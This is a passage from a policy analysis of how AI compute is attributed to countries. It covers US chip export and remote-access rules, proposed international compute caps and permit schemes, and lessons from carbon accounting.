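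A second set of limits applied to companies. An American or allied company could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which let it build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep most of its chips in favoured countries. An American company with a million H100-equivalents would have faced these limits:

| Where the chips stand | Largest share | Chips |
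|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group | 7% | 70,000 |

A French company would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but not the first one. According to BIS, the shares were based on all the advanced chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so chips it rented from others did not count. The company also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

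The Diffusion Rule therefore mixed location with headquarters. Poland was in the middle group, and the American company in the table could have put 70,000 chips there, which is more than Poland's whole national allocation. Chips that came in under the company's universal approval did not use up the allocation, while chips that an unapproved Polish firm bought under an ordinary licence did. Two identical servers in the same Warsaw building could have been in different accounts. (Polish companies could also apply for an approval of their own, for named sites up to a fixed scale.)

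The rule also controlled some models trained on the chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the weights (trained parameters) of unpublished AI models that took 10^26 operations or more to train, including models trained abroad on controlled chips. A Chinese developer using 10,000 rented H100s in Malaysia at full speed would have reached 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Taking the model home would then have required a licence, unless the developer published the weights.

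### Withdrawal in May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

The list of 18 included only ten of the EU's 27 members, even though goods move freely between all of them. Poland, Portugal and Austria were among those left out, which helps explain the diplomatic complaint. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from both industry and allied governments. Microsoft argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting American chips.

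Defenders of the rule thought that the location of the largest data centres mattered for security in itself, and that a limit per country would also leave fewer chips to smuggle. The AI company Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule and to lower the volume that buyers could order without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones.

Neither side's predictions were tested, because the main limits never applied. The rental market kept growing, but the allocations alone would not have stopped it, because they limited how many chips could be located in a country such as Thailand, not who could use them. The control on model weights came closer to limiting Chinese customers, but BIS stopped enforcing that too.

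BIS promised a replacement and took eighteen months to produce one. The limits remained in the regulations in the meantime, and CustomsMobile's copy still contained the 25% limit in August 2026.

### A bill in Congress and a rule without it

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* reports, citing CNBC, that the bill could let the government control cloud access to chips as it controls equipment shipments. The Senate had not approved the bill by mid-November.

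In another set of rules, BIS was already moving towards regulating who uses chips. Also in January, it published conditions in the Federal Register (2026) for licensing the sale of some advanced chips to China itself. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

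Then, on 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", without waiting for the Senate. An interim final rule takes effect before public comment and can change afterwards. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and the law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided.

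The rule treats a company as a restricted user if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A company might try to avoid the rule by moving its headquarters or spinning off a subsidiary, so BIS also expects suppliers to look at direct and indirect ownership and control.

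**What counts as access.** WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule never defines "remote access". Instead, the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review converts that into 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

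If the developer renting 70,000 H100-equivalents from the data centre in H were Chinese, it would be using about 92 times the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule "looks through the direct customer", so it also covers a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

The threshold depends on how many chips a data centre provides, regardless of how long they are used. On the rule's wording, a data centre that gives a Chinese firm access to 700 H100s all year stays below it, while one that provides 800 for a single month exceeds it, although the first provides more than ten times as much computation. The threshold also applies to each data centre rather than each user, so a firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any of them needing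 a licence. BIS tried to limit this by adding together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads, including over digital connections. The ten sites might count as linked if the firm ran one training job across all of them.

The rule lets restricted companies rent any amount of compute for a system that only recommends products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Its text also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement.

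A company that sells chips to a data centre must now know who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects the seller to obtain records of the data centre's own customer checks and to be able to hand them over. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. The data centre also needs a licence if it buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

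The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't make clear which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

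The location of the chip still matters. The rule also requires a licence, regardless of who uses the chips, to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only certain preapproved companies. An American company can thus bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence before renting more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese customer.

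### Was renting already illegal?

BIS claims that some of this was never allowed. In its view, the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China also covered chips bought to serve that entity remotely, if the entity was the only or main user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the compute. BIS advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

The regulation's wording gives the claim limited support. "For an entity" could include a customer for whom an operator bought the chips, especially if that customer rents nearly all of them. But the regulation's example is a Chinese cloud or data server provider located abroad, which has the chips rather than renting them. BIS's earlier advice on computing services also weighed against the claim, and the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new powers.

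The missing law could also become a problem for the new rule. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of it. The doubt is more about regulating chip rentals than chip shipments. BIS's power to require a licence for a shipment is well established, and it can ask how the buyer will use the chip. Treating an operator in Thailand as making a regulated transfer when it signs a new rental contract for chips that have not moved is a bigger step.

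### Nvidia's 50% condition

Nvidia started restricting its customers before the government did. In July 2026 it more than halved its list of approved buyers in Asia and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026).

The *Financial Times* then reported that Nvidia had verbally told data centre customers to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese in future contracts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction to the demand: "It will definitely hurt business." CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported in the week of the new rule that Nvidia would not currently sell to companies that lease more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Nvidia did not respond to CNBC's request for comment. The reports agree on a limit of about half but differ on whether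 it covers existing business.

A limit on the share of chips gives different results from a limit on the amount.

| Data centre | H100s rented to Chinese firms | Nvidia's reported condition | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | New threshold of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%) | No sale | Licence needed | Below |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 (40%) | Sale allowed | No licence | Licence needed |
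| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 (1%) | Sale allowed | No licence | Licence needed |

Nvidia's condition would have excluded a small operator that depended on Chinese customers but allowed a very large one to rent those customers fifty times as many chips. The new threshold closes that gap, and a data centre of any size can now need a licence if it rents 758 H100s to Chinese customers.

Sellers reportedly soon went further than either test. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report of 26 November that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply no chips if the neoclouds rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The law allows rentals below the threshold, but a flat ban makes sense for sellers because it is much easier to check than a running total across linked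 sites, and a seller that gets the total wrong can be liable.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Moonshot's case shows why a rule based only on host countries would have been weak. The White House says the company trained a model in Thailand, and CNBC reported in early November that it had also tried to get access to Nvidia chips through Europe. The new threshold applies to Moonshot in both places, while the extra licences for Thailand and its neighbours would not have covered Europe.

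### How far the counts diverge

Richardson and colleagues' data on data centres outside the United States show roughly how much the result depends on whether one counts by host country or by operator. Counting by host assigns none of these projects to the United States. Counting by operator assigns it 18% of the projects and 48% of the investment, because the average American-operated project is worth about four times as much as the average of the others.

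The true American-operated share of investment could be much higher than 48%, because some projects have no identified operator. It is 75% among projects with a known operator, and would be 84% overall if all the unidentified operators were American. These figures include spending on land, buildings and power as well as chips, so the American share of compute may differ from the share of investment.

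*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates a country's control over compute into territory, provider and chip vendor. A data centre in Lyon that an American cloud company fills with Nvidia chips is French by territory but American by provider and vendor. If a French company runs it, only the vendor is American. The vendor is the hardest of the three for a government to replace, and BIS can regulate a French operator's rental contracts because the chips come from an American vendor.

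None of the three is the customer, and the location of the customer's headquarters now determines whether the chips need a licence. The records that BIS expects data centres to keep could help fill this gap for Chinese users. They would not show how much compute American or Indian companies rent abroad, information that a limit on every country's use of compute would also require.

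## Proposed caps and permits for AI compute

The American rules determine which chip shipments and rentals need a licence, but they do not limit total global compute. Several researchers have proposed limits on AI compute, but no government has adopted any. Most proposals would limit individual training runs or companies rather than give each country an allowance, which avoids part of the attribution problem. Policymakers would still have to decide which government registers a chip or reports a training run, and that is hardest when a developer rents chips abroad.

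### Limits on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either country could refuse. Further training of models that already exist when the treaty starts would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers have published the weights of many of these models and nobody can recall the copies.

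The main limit is below what some developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The drafters chose a low limit partly because training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP does today.

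Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify thresholds. The four are the draft treaty and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table applies these thresholds to the data centre in country H, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents.

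| Proposal | Training runs banned above (FLOP) | Time the data centre in H needs to reach the limit | Clusters banned above | Clusters supervised above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | 2.8 hours | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 28 hours | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 116 days | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 116 days | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

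The times assume that every chip runs at full speed, and the cluster sizes assume that each H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second. *A Narrow Path* would not allow the data centre in H, while the draft treaty would let it operate under constant inspection. The limits apply to a single run or cluster, so a country with fifty data centres faces the same limits as a country with one. An earlier draft that Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold.

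### Which government registers the chips

The draft treaty would require each government to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at realistic speeds they would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The new American threshold for renting chips to Chinese firms is about 47 times higher. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Governments would have 120 days to compile it and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval from the treaty's technical body before moving AI chips.

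The treaty defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction". Its first article requires governments to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the word covers more than territory. If jurisdiction includes a state's companies abroad, the data centre in H could belong on H's register, on O's or on both.

The practical provisions favour H. The country where a suspected site is located must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request, and inspectors must be at the training facility to approve a medium-sized run. Both provisions require access to buildings in H, which O cannot grant.

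Training runs are different, because the government with jurisdiction over whoever conducts a run must report it. If the developer in R trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on its rented chips, R has to report the run, and H arguably does too. Reporting the same run twice does no harm, since neither country has an allowance to use up, and inspectors can compare the two reports. For banned research, the drafters want responsibilities to overlap. In their example, a company in one jurisdiction employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government is responsible for stopping the part under its authority.

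If R stays outside the treaty, its developers could still rent chips in H under the same limits and inspections. In their commentary on chip sales, the drafters mention a ban on such rentals, but only as a possible further step. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem to overstate the draft when they list it as the only one of their eight proposals to restrict cloud access for non-members.

A data centre in a country outside the treaty is a harder case. Members would normally refuse to send it new chips. But if H were outside the treaty and O were a member, the chips that O's company already had in H would appear on a member's register only if O's jurisdiction covered its companies' property abroad. Even then, O could list the chips but could not guarantee that inspectors would be let in.

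Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a separate arrangement because its political status complicates joining as a state. The drafters suggest copying the agreement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

### How complete the records would have to be

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verifying what chips do to be much harder than locating them. (Aaron Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty.) Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but most of the tools needed to check how the chips are used would take years to develop.

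Governments would not have to rely entirely on declarations for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that detection is much less reliable below that size. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is more than 600 times lower. A register that included sites that small would depend on sales records, reporting laws and local investigators, all of which the host government controls.

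Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to verify how chips are used. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours it can't account for are too few for a banned run.

At full speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 of the 876 million chip-hours that the data centre in H can supply in a year, so records would have to account for 99.97% of the year's chip-hours to rule out such a run. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, about 68% would be enough. The draft treaty's low limit is more cautious about model capabilities but requires far more complete records, which helps explain why the drafters want inspectors permanently on site.

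### Tradable permits for training

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph proposes a market instead of a fixed limit on each run. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies how tradable compute permits could align safety incentives across jurisdictions.

A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap the total compute for these runs in a given period. Developers would need a permit for each unit of compute, and could buy permits at auction or from each other. Random audits and rising penalties would make breaking the rules more expensive than following them.

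The number of permits a run needs would depend on its compute and a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The other has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The multiplier can also let total compute exceed the cap. If the regulator issues permits for 10^27 FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, together they can use 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. To keep the total at 10^27, the regulator would have to issue fewer permits as developers became safer. Otherwise the cap would limit estimated risk, which might be a better aim but depends on evaluators' judgement. Christoph chose compute because it is easier to verify than a model's capabilities, and the multiplier brings back some of the difficulty of verification.

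Christoph points out that cloud providers already record usage by the GPU-hour. Their bills identify the customer, so they could show how many permits the developer in R needs for its work in H, but not which government collects them. If H and R both adopted the scheme, that would depend on how each defined the runs it covered.

| | R covers developers based in R | R covers chips located in R |
|---|---|---|
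| H covers developers based in H | R collects | Nobody collects |
| H covers chips located in H | Both collect | H collects |

Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries recognise each other's audits. This would spare a developer a second safety evaluation, but not necessarily a second set of permits. He would spend auction revenue on audit capacity in countries that lack it, so the choice of who collects the revenue also affects how much money is available and who controls it.

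He acknowledges problems with his proposal. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he expects trouble over which runs count as high-stakes, over developers who game the thresholds, and over governments that might use the monitoring to spy on private research. He notes that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first, but he still thinks imperfect pricing works better than none. The article does not estimate what compute permits would cost or achieve.

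### A yearly limit on running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit inference, the computation used to run finished models for customers, and leave training alone. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. A public body would give each large AI company free allowances every year, which the company could use, sell or save. The allocation follows a formula from existing carbon markets:

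allowances = operations used × benchmark energy per operation × assistance factor

The assistance factor is normally 1, and the regulator can raise or lower it for individual companies. The paper gives the benchmark in watts per operation, although energy per operation is measured in joules.

Suppose the benchmark is 1 joule per trillion operations, and two companies each performed 10^27 operations last year, roughly what Bornstein and Bedi estimate for OpenAI. Each receives allowances for an average of 32 megawatts over the year. A company that uses 0.8 joules per trillion operations needs only 25 megawatts to repeat that work and can sell allowances for the other 7. One that uses 1.25 joules needs 40 megawatts, so it must buy allowances for another 8 or perform fewer operations.

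The paper also contains a proof that such a system reduces computation. Let x be the number of operations a company performs, a the cost of each operation, and k a number describing how quickly performance improves with more computation. Without a cap, the company maximises

u = −1/x^k − ax

The first term is the model's remaining error, which shrinks as x grows. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With a cap, the company can sell the right to perform an operation at a price b, so performing it costs a + b, and the best choice becomes

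x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its operations by 29%, from 10 to about 7.1. If it receives free allowances for 10 operations, it ends up better off than before, because it can sell the allowances for the 2.9 operations it no longer runs.

The proof is correct, but it shows the effect of a price more than that of a cap. The company's allowance does not appear in the formula for x, and the paper takes b as given. If the regulator issued more allowances than companies needed, b could fall to almost nothing and the saving would disappear. The model also assumes that performance depends on computation as it does when developers build larger models, but a company's inference depends largely on how many customers it has.

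The result is weaker still because the model covers only one year, so it leaves out how this year's use affects later allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU bases free allowances on a two-year average of output. If a company's allowances closely followed its own average use, an extra operation this year would add about half an allowance in each of the next two years. For a company exactly at the benchmark, that would replace most of the allowance it had just used. Total allowances would also rise with total use, so the system would reward efficiency without capping the industry's computation.

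Allowances go to companies, and the paper does not discuss rented chips. The developer in R would presumably need allowances for inference it ran in H, although O's company chose the chips that determine how efficient the work is. The paper also does not identify which government would regulate a company with customers worldwide. Bornstein and Bedi worry about "AI leakage", in which companies relocate to avoid the cost of allowances, so they want to give the allowances away. Their worry assumes that a company's obligations depend on its location. If they depended on the location of its customers, moving its offices or data centres would not change them.

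AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats inference as the safe use of compute. To pause improvements in the most advanced models, it suggests the government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. Because the limit is a share of each company's compute, the regulator would need to know the company's total, including compute it rents in other countries.

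### Counting everything behind a model

A limit on training needs a rule for which computation belongs to a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for thresholds based on compute or cost. Developers should count all the compute and money they use on a project, including failed versions, data preparation and work they buy from others. They may leave out freely available models and data made by others, and work done only to reduce risks to society. The other principles are to allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that auditors can check, set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and make regular updates.

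Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of why narrow counts mislead. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, but they say this figure left out the cost of a stronger model whose outputs helped to train it.

Under these principles, the developer in R would count the operations it rented in H as if it owned the chips. Companies that formally collaborate on a model count as a single developer. These rules work well for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the reports could not simply be added up into national totals. The compute used to train a "teacher" model, for instance, could count once towards that model and again towards every model that the same developer trained on its outputs. A partnership between a French and a Canadian company would file one report that did not divide the compute between France and Canada.

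The unit of compute also needs a standard. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Bornstein and Bedi use 133.8 trillion for the same chip and precision. The lower figure probably leaves out the specialised circuits that do most AI calculations. If two countries used these two ratings, one would report more than seven times as much compute as the other for identical hardware.

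### Who counts as the user

The data centre in H may run a chatbot that the developer in R sells to a hospital in a fourth country, S. Bornstein and Bedi would assign this inference to the developer because their proposal would regulate companies. A national account based on use would have to choose between R, whose developer rents the chips, and S, whose hospital staff use the answers. None of the permit or accounting proposals gives a rule for that choice, or for whether chips that a developer has reserved but not used should count against it.

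The verification proposals would collect more information about where chips are than about who uses them. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five require reports on compute use, but only two require cloud providers to check their customers' identity. The comparison covers technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty questions. Inspectors in H may not need to know a customer's country to enforce a ban on large training runs. But if R had an allowance for the compute its developers used, H's registry would show 100,000 chips without showing that R's developer was renting 70% of their time.

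## Which carbon accounting lessons carry over to compute, and which do not

Four questions help to judge a rule for counting emissions or compute: who can measure the quantity, who has legal power over it, what the count leaves out, and who objects. The table gives the answers for the eight climate cases and the two AI cases.

| Case | Who can measure it | Who has legal power | What the count misses | Who objects |
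|---|---|---|---|---|
| National inventories | Host government, from fuel and farm statistics | Host government | Emissions behind imports | Exporters, such as Denmark |
| Britain's carbon footprint | Statisticians with a trade model | Britain over its shoppers, but not over foreign factories | Reliable detail by sector and country | Governments wary of curbing consumption |
| Norwegian oil | Producing country, which taxes each barrel | Norway over licences, customers' governments over burning | How efficiently customers use the fuel | Oil producers |
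| International flights and ships | Fuel sellers, carriers or ports | Port, flag and home states, each in part | Everything, in national totals | Countries with big ports or big fleets |
| EU charge on foreign airlines | Airlines, from fuel logs | EU states, while the aircraft is at their airport | Long-haul flights, since 2012 | China, India, Russia and the United States |
| EU charge on imported goods | Foreign producers and their verifiers | EU, over importers | Services and most finished goods | Exporting countries |
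| California's imported power | Importers, from contracts and delivery tags | California, over importers | Dirty power reassigned to neighbours | Power traders and federal regulators |
| Trade in reductions | Project developers, against an assumed baseline | Host government, through authorisation | Tonnes that one side fails to enter | Sellers who want looser rules, campaigners who want stricter ones |
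| US chip controls | Exporters and data centres | United States, through its technology in the chips | Smuggled chips and small rentals | Less favoured allies and chip companies |
| Proposed compute caps | Host governments, inspectors and cloud companies | Host state over buildings, home states over companies | Small clusters and renters' nationality | Untested |

In most of these cases, whoever does the measuring already kept the records for another purpose. Governments count fuel and barrels to tax them, grid operators tag deliveries to run the grid, and cloud companies log chip-hours to bill customers. Rules that needed new records have been less successful. No government assigns aviation emissions by passengers' home countries, partly because airlines rarely publish who is on board. Britain's carbon footprint is an exception, but it depends on a large trade model and is not subject to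 a legal limit.

The cases differ more in who has legal power. One government has both the statistics and the authority for a national inventory. Several governments share authority over a ship, and no single government has authority over a whole supply chain. Objections usually come from those to whom a rule assigns a larger share. Nobody has yet opposed a compute cap the way airlines opposed the EU, but no government has tried to impose one.

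### One data centre, five counts

In the opening example, a company from O runs 100,000 H100-equivalents in H, a developer in R rents 70% of the chip-hours, and a firm in V designed the chips. Five possible rules give these results:

| Rule | H | O | R | V | Closest climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | National inventories |
| Operator | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | Nationality of the airline |
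| Use | 30,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 0 | Consumption account |
| Split between host and user | 65,000 | 0 | 35,000 | 0 | Half of each voyage |
| Chip supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | Extraction account |

Under the split rule, H keeps the 30,000 that serve its own users, and H and R each take half of the other 70,000. The use rule assigns compute to the country of the company that rents the chips. If the developer used half of its compute in H to answer questions from hospital staff in country S, a rule based on the final user would give R and S 35,000 each.

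*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that the Chinese company Tencent made with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The chips would be assigned to Japan if counted by operator, to China if counted by user, and to the United States if counted by supplier. If counted by location, they would be assigned to whichever country the Japanese company keeps them in.

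The choice between attributing compute by location and by ownership probably matters less to the United States than to most countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Both shares are high, although they use different years and units and the ownership figure leaves out all other American owners. The choice matters a great deal to smaller hosts. Comparing American and Chinese operators, weighted by investment, Richardson and colleagues found only American ones in 26 countries and only Chinese ones in 8.

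H's and R's accounts add up to 100,000 under each rule, so the total is wrong only when the governments choose different rules. The next table shows the sum of the two accounts.

| | R counts by use | R counts by location |
|---|---|---|
| H counts by location | 170,000 | 100,000 |
| H counts by use | 100,000 | 30,000 |

If H counts chips by location and R counts them by use, H reports 100,000 and R reports 70,000, so the 70,000 rented chips are counted twice. If H counts by use and R by location, H reports 30,000 and R reports none, so the rented chips appear in neither account. Both errors can occur even if each government publishes its method, applies it correctly and passes an audit.

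Carbon accounting can count emissions twice or miss them. If the United States had copied the EU's 2008 aviation law, a flight from San Francisco to London would have needed allowances for twice its emissions. When Californian utilities transferred coal power to their neighbours, its emissions dropped out of California's count and were not covered by any other cap.

### What carries over

The territorial rule has lasted largely because the government that has the fuel statistics can also tax or close the power station. Governments made an exception for petrol that commuters buy in Luxembourg and burn in France. Its emissions count toward Luxembourg's total, because Luxembourg has the sales data and can tax the fuel.

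H is in the same position for the chips in its territory, since it can count them and cut off their electricity, but the records of who uses them belong to O's company. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should keep such records for regulators and check their customers' identities, as airlines and banks already must. H could order the company to hand over the records because the building is in H, and O could because the company is based there. R's government can question its own developer but would need H or O to confirm the answer.

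A 2023 US executive order would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but BIS brought back part of the idea in a November 2026 rule, under which it expects data centres to keep records of their customer checks.

Some compute will be attributed to no country, just as emissions from bunker fuel are still assigned to none after thirty years of talks. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, suppliers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers, so some of the other 4 million may not yet have reached the country where they will run.

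A count by use would leave even more compute unassigned. The five developers that Epoch AI has measured together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the operating total. The rest serves thousands of other customers and the cloud companies' own products. Governments report bunker fuel on a separate line, so the world total can still be calculated. Without a similar line in compute accounts, nobody could tell a gap in the records from a cut in compute.

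California's experience with imported electricity is the best warning for any count based on contracts. Suppose R limits compute use and S does not. The developer in R sets up a subsidiary in S to sign the contract for the 70,000 chips. R's count drops to zero, although the same engineers keep running the same jobs. Tan expects renters to hide their real owners behind shell companies, disguise their location with private networks, and use several data centres at once to make a training run look smaller.

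California tried to ban such swaps based on motive, but found that a utility can nearly always give another reason. BIS looks at where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is easier to prove, but only if somebody can trace the owners. That test would catch the subsidiary in S. An independent company in S that rents the chips and sells the results to R is a harder case. BIS has also tried to cover customers who train models for a Chinese company, but a supplier may not know whom its customer is training models for.

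When a country counts conduct abroad, it provokes foreign governments even if companies comply, as the threat to Airbus orders showed in 2012. The same has happened with chips. Tan reports that when the United States extended its export controls to majority-Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China responded to this and to American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports. The two sides then suspended these measures for a year.

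In May 2026, six months before BIS's rule on rentals, Tan predicted that such a rule would cost host countries revenue and worsen relations, particularly with Southeast Asian governments. Allies also dislike laws that apply to a provider wherever it operates. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of European ownership and localisation, meant to effectively keep non-EU companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. An operator rule would attribute the data centres that worry these governments to the United States.

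Corresponding adjustments could account for rented chips by having H subtract 70,000 from its location count and R add 70,000. If only R fails to make its entry, the chips go uncounted, and if only H fails, they are counted twice. Under a cap, H has a strong incentive to make its entry and R has a strong incentive to omit its own. Even countries that volunteered to trade emission reductions have struggled to report their trades consistently. Compute has one advantage here, because O's company has billing records for both sides of the transaction and could send a copy to each government.

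### One large training run

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from one power station or a million cars, but the harm from AI compute depends on how the operations are divided among training runs. Suppose that R is allowed 10^27 operations a year. It could use that total for ten training runs of 10^26, which might each produce a powerful model, or for a million runs of 10^21, each too small for the draft treaty's inspectors to monitor.

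Regulators already focus on individual training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes American and EU thresholds for training compute that trigger duties to report, test the model and monitor incidents. Tan notes that one Chinese start-up, INF Tech, had remote access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, so the size of a run is an imperfect guide to its risk.

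Carbon accounts, like compute accounts, add up unlike things. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Christoph's risk multiplier would weight computation in a similar way. But the methane weight comes from physics and is the same for every country, while the risk multiplier depends on an evaluator's opinion of one developer.

The total limits how large a run can be. With 70,000 H100-equivalents at full speed, the developer in R could reach 10^26 operations in under 17 days. With 700, it would need more than four years. Inspectors could therefore use a record of who uses how many chips to identify where a large run is possible. The record would also help if a developer spread one run across data centres in several countries, since each host would see only its own part.

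The choice of cap also depends on its purpose. If governments want to prevent one dangerous model, they would naturally limit compute per run and use national totals mostly to check compliance. If they are worried about one country having far more AI capacity than another, they would want to limit the totals. Those totals would include millions of small jobs for an intelligence agency or an army, which Tan's examples of intelligence analysis suggest should count.

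### Bills instead of models

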